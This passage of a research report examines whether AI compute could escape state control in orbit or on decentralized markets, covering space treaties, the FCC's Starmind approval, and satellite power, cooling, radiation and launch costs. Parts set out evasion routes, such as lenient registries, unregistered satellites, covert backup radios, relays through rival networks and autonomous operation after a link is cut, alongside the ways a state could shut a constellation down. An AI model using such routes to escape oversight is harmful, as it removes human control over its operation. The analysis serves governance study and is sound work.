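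If wave power works as Panthalassa hopes, it would almost completely remove the fuel problem for small clusters of a few hundred accelerators, but it wouldn't remove the other ties to shore. A node that lost its satellite link could keep running the model it already had, but nobody on land would get the answers. It also couldn't receive a command to return to shore, so unless the company had programmed it to return by itself, it would keep sailing until its computers broke down.

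## Which state's law governs a satellite

The first premise of the argument for escape is plainly true in orbit. A platform at sea may be on some country's continental shelf or in its exclusive economic zone, but space has no such zones. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967) bars states from claiming any part of space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means." More than 110 states have joined the treaty, including nearly all that can launch a satellite.

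The same treaty makes the second premise false for almost any satellite. It makes states responsible for what private companies do in space, so a company is supposed to get a government's authorization before it starts.

### Supervision, liability and control

The Outer Space Treaty and two later conventions (United Nations, 2002) give states several roles toward a satellite, and one state often holds all of them.

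Article VI makes states responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The treaty does not define "appropriate". *Space-based Data Centers*, an article from the technology industry group Disruptive Competition Project, gives the usual reading, that the appropriate state is the one where the operator is incorporated.

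Article VII makes the launching state responsible for compensation. A launching state is any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one satellite can have several. Under the Liability Convention (1972), a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft even if nobody was at fault. For a collision in space, it must pay only if the state or people it is responsible for were at fault. If there are several launching states, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them.

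The convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of property. This easily covers a satellite falling on a house, but it fits software on a satellite that drains bank accounts much less well, because the space object itself has to cause the damage. Launching states therefore have much more reason to care where their satellites come down than what those satellites compute.

Under Article VIII, the state that has an object on its registry keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. The state of registry is the nearest equivalent to a ship's flag state. Going into space does not affect who owns the object, and if it comes down in another country, that country must return it to the state of registry. The United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (1975) requires a launching state to register each object it puts into orbit. If there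 are several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it.

| Role | Which state has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate state | Not defined, but usually the operator's home state | Authorizing and supervising the operator |
| Launching state | Any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility | Paying for damage |
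| State of registry | One of the launching states | Jurisdiction and control over the object |

Commentators sometimes confuse these roles. Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, writes in JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) that Article VI puts a satellite under the supervision of its launching state. Suppose a Canadian company buys a launch from India. India is a launching state and may have to pay if the satellite hits something, but Canada would normally have to supervise the company. If Sharma were right, an operator could choose which state supervises it by choosing where to buy its launch.

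States with none of these roles have few rights over the satellite. A warship may board a foreign ship on suspicion of piracy, but the space treaties give nobody a right to board or inspect a foreign satellite. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens only stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visits from other states. Article IX lets a state request consultations if it expects harmful interference with its own activities in space. A registered satellite is therefore protected from other states much as a flagged ship is, and perhaps better.

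### Supervising by license

Officials can't inspect a satellite in person once it is in orbit, so governments supervise satellites mostly through licenses. The United States licenses launches, the use of radio frequencies, and remote sensing (observing the Earth from space). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) handles the frequencies. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the FCC assigns them so that users don't interfere with each other. It also sets deadlines for using them, so that companies can't hold unused frequencies that others want.

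Satellites have always needed radio, so the FCC has been able to attach other conditions to its licenses, including rules on space debris. That authority is not entirely secure, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision made it harder for federal agencies to regulate without explicit instructions from Congress. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that leaders of the House Science Committee have written to the FCC about its authority over space safety and traffic.

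A satellite operator licensed in one country needs market access, which is permission to use radio frequencies, before it can serve customers in another. The second country's government can refuse regardless of who registered the satellite, but refusal doesn't shut down the computers on board. In April 2026 the FCC dismissed a group of market access applications because it thought they would disrupt its existing plan for the frequencies. By late November it was moving to mirror foreign satellite rules, with a vote due in December, according to SatNews' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX Starmind Constellation* (2026).

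### The approval of a million data-center satellites

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centers, a system it calls Starmind. The FCC (2026) opened the application to public comment five days later and approved it on November 25. Smith counts nine companies on a list of such projects kept by the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organization. Five are American and so need the FCC's approval, but only SpaceX has received it.

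SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 25, 2033. It must have 10 percent of the total in orbit by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040. The first deadline is very easy to meet, but the last may be impossible. In NPR's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the whole plan "a fantasy".

Most of the other conditions are about radio. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use two radio bands only for backup and emergency control. SpaceX can't demand protection from other users' interference, and it must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference. The license lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that the first satellite is working.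 The FCC put off deciding whether SpaceX may dispose of some satellites without letting them burn up in the atmosphere. None of the reported conditions concerns what the computers may run.

Laser links could eventually weaken the FCC's authority over satellites, because the FCC licenses radio and not light. A constellation that used no radio would need no frequencies from the FCC, so the government would have to supervise it through the launch license or pass a new law. SpaceX still needs FCC frequencies because it wants radio for controlling satellites in an emergency.

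Objectors included the American Astronomical Society and two competing satellite operators, Viasat and Amazon. The FCC found that the project "serves the public interest" and is consistent with the agency's debris rules. It also decided that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers had argued that the FCC should consider these effects because no other licensing agency could.

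Environmental groups had asked for a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions. PEER (2026), an organization of public employees, stressed that it wanted an "actual review" and took no position on whether the FCC should approve the project. SpaceX replied that the act "plainly does not apply to operations in space", arguing that the effects would be entirely outside US jurisdiction. CSE, another commenter, answered that the FCC can't separate what happens in orbit from the launches and re-entries. In July, DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER asked for a single review of all such projects in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026).

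SpaceX is disputing only how far the environmental act extends, not claiming to be outside American law. The Bates family won its Sealand firearms case on similar grounds. Congress could extend the act to satellites operated by American companies.

### The legal vacuum

Sharma's article contains the strongest version of the claim that orbital data centers are entering a "legal vacuum". He calls them "Legal Ghost Ships" that no democratic government can audit or subpoena. He is right that if somebody steals an Indian user's data from an American satellite, an Indian court can't seize the server, and that no treaty obliges the United States to enforce Indian privacy law.

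But he also accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over SpaceX's satellites, which is hard to reconcile with a legal vacuum. He then claims that orbital AI systems "cannot be easily shut down, sanctioned, or inspected". Inspection is difficult because nobody can go up and look at the hardware, but a court can order a cooperative or law-abiding company to send the shutdown command.

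A recent case suggests that companies yield quickly to government pressure. *Space race or space divide*, in The Space Review, describes how commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the area of the conflict between Iran and the United States under pressure from the US government, which didn't need to interfere with the satellites themselves. The article cites this case to warn poorer countries against relying on orbital data centers owned by American or Chinese companies, because the US or Chinese government could cut off their access. This concern is nearly the opposite of Sharma's and has better evidence.

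Giannoni-Crystal (2026) argues in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* that moving data to orbit does not necessarily put it in a legal vacuum, because many privacy laws don't depend on where the server is. New York, for example, requires a business to notify New York residents when somebody steals their private information, even if the theft happens in orbit.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reaches further. It covers companies with an establishment in the EU, wherever they process the data, and foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. It also applies wherever a member state's law applies under international law, as it does on ships registered in that state. Giannoni-Crystal thinks this arguably includes a data center on a satellite registered by a member state, though the EU's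 highest court has not yet dealt with the provision.

She admits that enforcing these laws is much harder. She quotes a report for the European Data Protection Board, which found that enforcement against companies with no property in the EU seems "very difficult, if not impossible". In 2025, Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese chatbot service DeepSeek to suspend its processing. The app disappeared from app stores, but Italians could still use the website. DeepSeek's servers were on the ground, and an orbital company with no presence in Italy would have been little harder to regulate.

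Giannoni-Crystal expects enforcement to remain feasible for now because operators will have ground stations, assets or customers in some country. She worries that links between satellites might one day let operators work without any of these. That seems unlikely for any company that sells its services, since its customers and its bank would still be on Earth.

The state that licenses the satellite or is home to its operator can therefore apply and enforce its law. Other states are in much the same position as Britain with 4chan. Their law may apply, but only another government can make the company obey it.

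### What the rules leave out

No US license is designed specifically for computing in orbit. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, the general assumption is that the rules for an activity on land also apply to it in space, but many of them would be impractical there. One example is a rule that relies on an inspector visiting the building. The US Office of Space Commerce has proposed a "mission authorization" system for new kinds of space business. The Disruptive Competition Project wants Congress to put one regulator in charge and let it make exceptions where a rule can't work in space. The United States already has the authority to fill this gap in its regulation, and Article VI arguably obliges it to do so.

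Data protection has the opposite problem, since several states may claim the same data. The EU restricts exports of personal data to countries with weaker protection. If the data goes into orbit, it isn't clear which country the EU would treat as the destination. One candidate is the country that licensed the satellite.

In Bloomberg Law's *'Digital Flag State' Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe proposes that regulators rule that a satellite's data, like the satellite itself, is under the jurisdiction of the state of registry. An American satellite would count as US soil for privacy and export rules, provided that its hardware kept foreign actors out. Yaffe imagines an American bank that sends a fraud-detection model to a satellite, which passes over a country under US sanctions twenty minutes later. A cautious compliance officer might wonder whether the bank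 had exported the model to that country. Under Yaffe's rule, passing over a country would have no legal effect, and other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations where data goes up and comes down.

Yaffe's point about passing over a country should be uncontroversial, because no state is sovereign over orbit and the country below therefore has no territorial claim on the satellite. A short statement from regulators could reassure the banks. Limiting data laws to ground stations is a much bigger change. The GDPR often applies because a company has customers in Europe, and under Yaffe's plan it would stop applying to their data while the data was in orbit. The United States can't make that change by reinterpreting its own rules, because the EU would have to agree, and it has little reason to. Yaffe is also an executive at Aetherflux, a startup that plans to build orbital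 data centers and would benefit from having one regulator instead of many.

The proposal would also give operators more reason to register their satellites in a state with weak data laws, since only that state's law would apply to data in orbit.

Sales of satellites create another gap. Suppose a German company buys a working satellite that the United States launched and registered. Only a launching state can be the state of registry, so Germany can't take over the registration unless it had a part in the launch. The United States keeps jurisdiction and control and can still be liable for damage years later, while Germany probably has the duty to supervise the new owner. The Registration Convention allows agreements about jurisdiction and control only among launching states. With two states responsible for the satellite, each might expect the other to deal with a problem.

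Legal and practical control can also be in different countries without any sale. The FCC (2026) licensed a constellation for the American company AST SpaceMobile, which has announced with its partner Vodafone that its operations center will be in Germany. The United States would have legal control of the satellites, but German police could reach the people sending the commands. The FCC noted that the location was still subject to its future decisions.

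### Swarm's launch without permission

An operator might try to avoid a strict regulator by launching from another country. Swarm Technologies, a California startup, did this in January 2018. The FCC had rejected its application to operate four tiny communications satellites called SpaceBEEs. According to Gizmodo, the agency was concerned that they were too small for the US tracking network to detect routinely. The Los Angeles Times' *'Move fast and break things,' satellite edition* (2018) reported that Swarm launched them anyway on a rocket owned by the Indian government. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorization from any government regulator.

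According to the FCC's settlement order (2018), Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC found out. It agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. Via Satellite (2019) reported that Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was "probably not significant enough to deter" others.

The SpaceBEEs were subject to law throughout. India was a launching state because the satellites launched from its territory on its rocket, and it would have had to pay if one of the satellites had damaged something on the ground in another country. The United States was the appropriate state to supervise Swarm. Launching from India gave the company no legal advantage, because American law still applied to it there.

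The case is less reassuring about enforcement. The FCC didn't prevent the launch, and once the satellites were in orbit no order could bring them back. It could refuse Swarm's future applications, but that was a serious threat only because Swarm's business depended on getting approval for a much larger constellation. The FCC approved further launches, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021. An operator that wanted only one launch and no American customers would have cared much less about its standing with the FCC, though it would still have needed to keep its staff and owners outside the United States, beyond the reach of US authorities.

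### Lenient registries and unregistered satellites

A more careful operator could set up in a country with permissive rules from the start. The Disruptive Competition Project warns that space companies may copy shipping companies and seek flags of convenience, and it wants Congress to prevent this. The Registration Convention makes the practice fairly easy in one respect, because it lets each state set the conditions for its own registry. The state must tell the UN the object's launching states, launch date and location, orbit and "general function", but it has no fixed deadline. It doesn't have to name the owner or describe the computers on board.

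In another respect the convention is stricter than the law of the sea, because only a launching state may register a satellite, while any state may register a ship. A country with no rockets or launch sites would have to procure a launch to qualify, and the convention leaves it unclear whether a private company's purchase counts as procurement by its home state. If it does, an operator could create a subsidiary in a willing country, buy a launch elsewhere and register the satellite in the subsidiary's country.

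The willing country would take a bigger risk than a shipping registry does. It would be responsible under Article VI for what the company did in space and could owe unlimited compensation for damage on the ground. CSE points out that if SpaceX disposed of 99 percent of a million satellites properly, 10,000 derelicts would remain. A small state might accept a few satellites on these terms but would be unwise to accept a very large constellation. The country that provided the launch would share the liability, so it would also have reason to examine the operator closely.

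Large, rich states can also be lenient. In July 2026 the FCC adopted reforms that removed many of its licensing and operating rules, although they also required operators to share tracking data. An American company that wants light regulation for AI in orbit may have no reason to leave the United States.

An operator could also leave its satellite unregistered, which might be less dangerous than operating a ship without a flag. Any warship may board such a ship, and the space treaties have no equivalent rule. An unregistered satellite still belongs to its owner, its launching states are still liable for it, and the owner's home state still has to supervise the owner. It has no state of registry with jurisdiction and control under Article VIII, but a launching state could register it at any time. Another government would need a separate legal justification, such as self-defense, to disable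 it.

It would also be of little use, because the home state's power over the owner doesn't depend on registration. To escape that power, the owner would need to live in a state that is outside the treaty or has left it, which Article XVI allows on a year's notice. The owner would then have to get the satellite launched. Launching from a ship on the high seas would remove the territorial connection, but the owner would still need a rocket. Nearly every country that can build one has joined the treaty and would be liable for the satellite if it launched it.

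## Orbital data centers and what they need from the ground

Data centers in orbit seem more likely than those at sea to satisfy the last two premises of the argument for escape, which are that no state can enforce its will on the compute and that the compute can keep running without support from shore. A satellite gets its power from the Sun and, unlike a barge, never has to come into port. Companies have put very little AI hardware in orbit so far, so most of the evidence comes from designs, ground tests and calculations.

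### What was in orbit by late 2026

In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one H100 chip. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a cost study by the AI research organization Forethought, reports that the 12 satellites of China's Three-Body Computing Constellation have run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. Those satellites were launched in May 2025 with a combined capacity of about 5 quadrillion operations per second, roughly that of two or three H100s. By comparison, Google's Omaha site has the capacity of about 199,000 H100s.

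The plans are far larger. The table follows the Secure World Foundation's list, which Shi and Christensen (2026) compiled in May in *To ODC or not to ODC*. For SpaceX, the table gives the licensed altitudes rather than the wider range the company first requested.

| Venture | Country | Satellites planned | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (Starmind) | US | Up to 1,000,000 | 500–1,002 km |
| Starcloud | US | 88,000 | 600–850 km |
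| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | US | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | US | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km |
| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | US | 81 in the reference design | About 650 km |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (Three-Body) | China | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km |
| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | China | 16 | 700–800 km |
| TakeMe2Space | India | 6 | Low Earth orbit |
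| Space Compass | Japan | 3 or more | Geostationary orbit |

SpaceX showed the design of its first data center satellite, AI1, in June 2026. It is 70 meters wide and supplies its computers with 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak (Quartz, 2026), enough for about one rack of Nvidia's current servers. A retailer's blog post reports that Elon Musk raised the average to about 160 kilowatts in July (Basenor, *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite*, 2026). SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and hopes to start producing and deploying thousands of AI satellites in late 2027. Nvidia has worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computing platform for space (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, December 1, 2026). Google has tested its chips on the ground. It booked a rocket in November (Jewett, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher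 from Blue Origin*, 2026).

### Powering and cooling one megawatt

One megawatt would run about 700 accelerators if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, as assumed for the barge. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. Panels that convert 30 percent of it produce about 408 watts per square meter, so a megawatt takes about 2,450 square meters of panels, or about a third of a soccer field.

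Expensive cells made for spacecraft can reach 30 percent efficiency. Quartz reports 250 watts per square meter for AI1, so a megawatt would take 4,000 square meters. Starlink satellites use cheap silicon cells, which Forethought expects to lose about 8 percent of their output each year, leaving 66 percent after five years. Designers have to start with a larger array to allow for this loss.

The panels produce power only in sunlight, so most of the ventures have chosen a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and almost never enters the Earth's shadow. SpaceX is a partial exception. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a filing to the FCC, includes a sample layout in which half the satellites would fly at an inclination of about 30 degrees. Those satellites would cross the shadow on every orbit and need batteries to keep working.

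There is no air or water in orbit to carry the computers' heat away, so the satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσT⁴A

where ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator), σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power), T is the temperature in kelvins and A is the area. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, and an emissivity of 0.9, one face of a panel radiates about 413 watts per square meter. Counting both faces, a megawatt needs about 1,200 square meters of radiator, half the area of the solar panels.

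A real radiator also absorbs some sunlight and some heat from the Earth. Forethought's formula allows for this and gives a radiator area of about 1,400 square meters at 300 kelvins. The formula seems to use the same reflectivity for sunlight and the Earth's infrared radiation, but white paint reflects the infrared less well. Correcting this adds roughly 100 square meters, but keeping the panels edge-on to the Sun would reduce the area by more than that.

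The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a slightly warmer radiator can be much smaller. By Forethought's figures, a panel at 40°C gets rid of 37 percent more heat than one at 20°C. The chips limit how warm the radiator can be, because they start to slow down at about 83°C and the coolant has to be well below that.

Weight is a bigger problem than area. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram, so shedding a megawatt would take 77 tonnes of them. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could shed 175 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to 3–6 tonnes. Nobody has flown such radiators at this scale, and Shi and Christensen still list heat among the main technical questions. But even 77 tonnes is only about half of what SpaceX's new Starship rocket is supposed to lift, so heat looks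 like a matter of cost rather than a physical barrier.

### Radiation

Radiation slowly wears chips out, and single particles can flip bits in memory or corrupt a calculation. Google put one of its own AI chips in a proton beam to measure both effects. The Project Suncatcher paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), estimates a dose of about 150 rads a year behind 10 millimeters of aluminum in Google's chosen orbit, or 750 rads over a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, but nothing failed permanently even at 15,000.

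Silent errors, in which the chip gives a wrong result without warning, occurred about once every 17 rads of radiation. In orbit that would be about nine a year for each chip, which hardly matters when the chip is used to answer questions. A training run on 10,000 such chips would have one about every six minutes. The paper does not establish how much these errors would harm training.

These results apply to a low orbit. Forethought estimates the dose at 800 kilometers at 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so within one or two years it would reach the level at which Google's memory malfunctioned. SpaceX's sample layout puts half its satellites at 946 kilometers or higher, where they would need thicker shielding or more radiation-resistant chips. This may not matter yet, because the FCC has accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 kilometers, according to Canales (2026) in *Starmind*.

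### Links between satellites and to the ground

Starlink's lasers carry about 100 gigabits per second. To train large models in orbit, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits per second between neighboring satellites, a hundred times as much. Such rates are hard to reach over long distances because a laser beam spreads out. Over 5,000 kilometers the spot grows to at least 95 meters in radius, so a 10-centimeter telescope catches almost none of the light.

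To let satellites exchange data quickly, Google proposes flying 81 of them in a cluster two kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. In the laboratory, it has sent 800 gigabits per second in one direction across a short gap. Nobody has yet flown this many satellites so close together, and one that lost control could hit the others.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a proposal for a structure of about 10 megawatts, excludes training because the links that training needs are "currently impractical in orbit". Forethought also expects the first orbital data centers to do only inference. Starcloud's long-term plan is to dock large modules to one structure and connect them with cables, which would avoid the problem but require assembly in space.

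Getting answers to the ground is easier. Starmind will send its traffic by laser to Starlink satellites, which will relay it to licensed ground stations, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). As on the barge, text would need little capacity, under 3 megabits per second for one AI1 satellite.

Laser links can be much faster, though clouds can block the beam. In 2023, a NASA experiment sent data from orbit to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits per second, fast enough to transfer the weights of a trillion-parameter model in 40 seconds.

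### The price of reaching orbit

Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Forethought thinks this is possible within three to five years, but only if launch prices fall from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $100. At $100, it estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing would cost $35.0 billion over five years, compared with $37.6 billion for a grid-connected site on land. At $250, the orbital cost rises to $48.2 billion. Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion of each total.

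Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give a higher threshold of $200 per kilogram. Their example is a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms, generates 28 kilowatts and lasts five years. At that price, launching it costs about $810 per kilowatt per year, which is within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers spend on electricity. This leaves out the cost of building the satellite, so $200 is the price at which launch would stop being prohibitively expensive, not the price at which an orbital data center would match the total cost of one on land.

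Canales is much more doubtful, and reports that in four independent cost models, orbital computing costs about one and a half to more than three times as much as computing on land. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed SpaceX's application. But Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX's own filing for its stock market listing describes the technology as unproven and raises questions about whether orbital data centers would be commercially viable.

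The disagreement is mostly about Starship, which had reached orbit only twice by the time Canales wrote. SpaceX would have to fly each stage about ten times to launch payloads for close to $100 per kilogram. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if they keep dropping by 20 percent every time the total mass launched doubles. That would take about 180 Starship launches a year, and regulators have so far cleared about 145.

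An operator that isn't SpaceX would also have to pay SpaceX's profit margin. Google's paper estimates that if each part is used ten times, launches would cost $60 per kilogram, but customers would pay up to $250. By Forethought's figures, orbit would still be 28 percent more expensive than land at $250 per kilogram. Customers may have few other rockets to choose from. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reported that Starcloud, which raised the money in August 2026, would find launches hard to book once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

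### Keeping a constellation at full strength

Google's design and Forethought's model both use a satellite lifetime of five years, the same as Starlink's. Some satellites last longer, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give 12.5 years for Iridium's communications satellites. But AI chips go out of date quickly, so a commercial operator has little reason to pay for a satellite that lasts longer than its chips are useful.

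An operator has to replace a fifth of a constellation every year to keep its size constant. TechSpot (2026) reports that AI1 supplies about 70 kilowatts per ton, so each satellite should weigh about 1.7 tonnes. A reusable Starship carrying 150 tonnes could lift 87 of them if they fit inside. The table applies these figures to three constellation sizes.

| Constellation | Satellites | Launches to build it | Launches per year to maintain it |
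|---|---|---|---|
| Same power as the 10,000-accelerator barge (14 MW) | 117 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Same power as Google's Omaha site (237 MW) | 1,975 | 23 | 5 |
| Everything SpaceX's license allows (120 GW) | 1,000,000 | 11,500 | 2,300 |

Forethought assumes heavier hardware, which would roughly triple the number of launches needed. Even on the optimistic numbers, 145 Starship launches a year carrying nothing else could sustain only about 63,000 satellites. SpaceX aims to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says in its stock market filing "will require thousands of launches per year", according to Canales.

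A small constellation would need far fewer launches. Two could put 10,000 accelerators into orbit, as many as the barge holds, and the operator wouldn't need another rocket for years. Refusing to launch replacements would therefore be a slow way to stop the constellation.

### Without help from the ground

If the operator of those 117 satellites lost all support from the ground, the solar panels and radiators would keep working, but nobody could replace failed chips. Forethought assumes that about 9 percent of the chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with H100s on land. At that rate, about 62 percent would be left after five years, roughly as many as the aging panels could power. Replacing a satellite makes commercial sense after five years, but an operator that couldn't buy new chips would probably keep the old ones running for longer.

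The software would also have to recover from faults without human help. Google's tests suggest that radiation would make each host computer crash or restart about every 17 months. A program can restart a computer automatically, but satellites usually respond to a serious fault by shutting down all nonessential systems and waiting for instructions, and in this case nobody would send any.

A satellite also needs propellant to stay in orbit. At 600 kilometers, thin air gradually slows it, and it can use its thrusters to stay up only until the propellant runs out. Solar storms thicken the air and increase the drag. Satellites also have to avoid other objects. Each Starlink satellite makes 35 to 40 avoidance maneuvers a year, according to Forethought. The satellites can do this by themselves, but they need fresh tracking data. However, SpaceX moves its satellites even when the risk of collision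 is extremely low, so a small fleet that stopped maneuvering might go years without being hit.

An abandoned constellation could therefore keep computing for several years, but it couldn't grow.

### What a state could do

The cheapest step by far is to order the operator to switch the satellites off, which costs little more than a court case. One command could stop the computers, and a second could lower the satellites until they burned up in the atmosphere. This works only if the operator obeys and still controls the satellites.

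If the operator refused, a state could disconnect the ground stations on its territory, though this would also cut off customers of any other satellites those stations serve. Every station is on some state's territory, but a state would need help to close those abroad. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures*, a University of Virginia study, reports that China is building tracking and command stations in Africa, South America and elsewhere, which American officials couldn't close by themselves.

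A state can also jam radio links by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. This costs much less than attacking a satellite, but operators can adapt. When Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX largely solved the problem with software updates. Iran's jamming in 2026 was more effective. Forethought reports that users initially lost over 80 percent of their data, and that SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 percent in some areas without fully restoring service. Jamming also disrupts other users of the same frequencies, and it works only near the jammer. A satellite in low orbit passes out of range within minutes and can send its data down somewhere else. Radio jamming also doesn't affect the laser links between satellites.

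Breaking into the control system might work better. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through a single weakness on the ground. An attacker who could send commands to a constellation might turn it off without the operator's help.

Destroying satellites is the most expensive option. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while an ordinary communications satellite costs a few million to replace. Shooting down all 117 would cost more than a billion dollars. Each hit would also scatter debris that could strike other countries' satellites and the attacker's own. At the higher altitudes SpaceX is licensed to use, that debris could stay in orbit for centuries. The United States promised in 2022 not to test such missiles destructively.

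Some weapons would create much less debris. China, Russia and the United States are all developing spacecraft that can approach a satellite and disable it, and US intelligence believes China is working on microwave weapons that would destroy the electronics. These could disable a few satellites, but an attacker would have to maneuver close to each one. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many at once, but it would damage every country's satellites and violate the Outer Space Treaty.

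### Whether cutting the link would be enough

A government may not need to touch the satellites, because it could cut their link to the ground. The computers would keep running, but a company that sells answers could not deliver them to its customers, as would also be the case at sea. Starmind would be especially easy to cut off because all its normal traffic goes through Starlink, which the same company runs.

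But some work needs hardly any contact with the ground. A program could spend weeks on a design or a piece of research and then send a short report. Amateur radio satellites often transmit at about 10 kilobits per second, and hobbyists receive them with small antennas. No government could find every such antenna. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about three seconds to send, but a trillion-parameter model would take 25 years, so the link would suit reports and instructions but not moving the model.

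The operator would have to plan for this before launch, since nobody can add a radio to a satellite afterward. A licensing agency that examined the design might notice an extra transmitter and ask what it was for. AI1 has backup radio links, but its owner has strong reasons to obey the US government.

Another satellite network could also relay the traffic if it had compatible lasers or radios and its operator agreed. One more order would close this route if that operator were under the same government, but orders might achieve nothing if it were under a rival government. This is most plausible for a state-backed constellation such as Three-Body, which NSDPI describes as part of China's wider military and intelligence strategy.

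Cutting the link too early could also prevent a shutdown, because the shutdown command has to travel over it. A government would do better to have the computers switched off first, and could then try to check from the ground that they stayed off. SpaceX acknowledges that infrared telescopes can detect its satellites' waste heat. A satellite has to get rid of 120 kilowatts while its computers are running, and its radiators would be noticeably colder if the computers were off.

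## How permissionless compute markets work and what they can run

A decentralized compute market lets independent owners rent their machines to strangers, usually with a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep together) to handle orders and payments. Barges and satellites are meant to operate outside any state's territory, but each machine in these markets is inside it, in somebody's data center, office or home. Supporters hope that spreading the machines among many owners will protect the network instead. If those owners are in many countries and no firm runs the network, it is unclear whom a government would order to shut it down. For AI, though, this helps only if the machines provide enough computing power and can run or train large models together.

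### One rental on Akash

Akash is a general market for cloud computing, increasingly aimed at AI. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a small company that wants to rent a GPU overnight writes a short file naming the program to run, the hardware it needs and the most the company will pay. (A GPU is a graphics processor, and AI accelerators are a specialized kind.) The company also deposits at least about $5 in ACT, a credit worth $1. The blockchain records the request, and providers have about five minutes to bid.

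Providers bid a price per block, the batch of transactions that the blockchain adds about every six seconds. In the network's own example, three providers bid 9,000, 8,500 and 9,200 millionths of an ACT. The company accepts the lowest bid, which comes to $5.10 an hour. This creates a lease that fixes the price and reserves the machine. The company then sends the full job description, including any credentials for downloading private software, directly to the provider, so these details never appear on the blockchain (Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes this step). The program usually starts within a minute.

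The network holds the deposit in escrow and pays the provider a little from it with each block. If the company deposited $50 and closes the lease after 5,000 blocks, or a bit over eight hours, the provider has earned $42.50 and the company gets $7.50 back. The job also ends if the deposit runs out or the provider closes the lease.

With escrow, neither stranger has to trust the other with more than a few seconds' rent. But the rent is charged for time regardless of results, so if the machine is slow or the program returns nonsense, the company keeps paying until it notices and closes the lease.

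A lease also ties the job to one provider. If the machine running it is destroyed, the job stops, and its owner has to start it again elsewhere unless they have already paid for a second copy. The network itself would survive. *Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) argues on Akash's behalf that machines in Seoul and Frankfurt will keep running if somebody attacks a data center in the Middle East.

### Checking the work

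Akash mostly leaves customers to judge the service they receive. This is good enough for a website, since anyone can see whether it loads. It works much less well for AI, because a provider could charge for a large model but run a smaller, cheaper one, and the customer might not be able to tell from the answers.

A network can catch false results by giving the same job to several machines and comparing their answers. Repeating every job would multiply the cost, so a network would normally repeat only a sample. The comparison fails if one person secretly owns all the machines that got the job. AI jobs are also harder to compare because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two machines that both ran the job correctly can give different answers.

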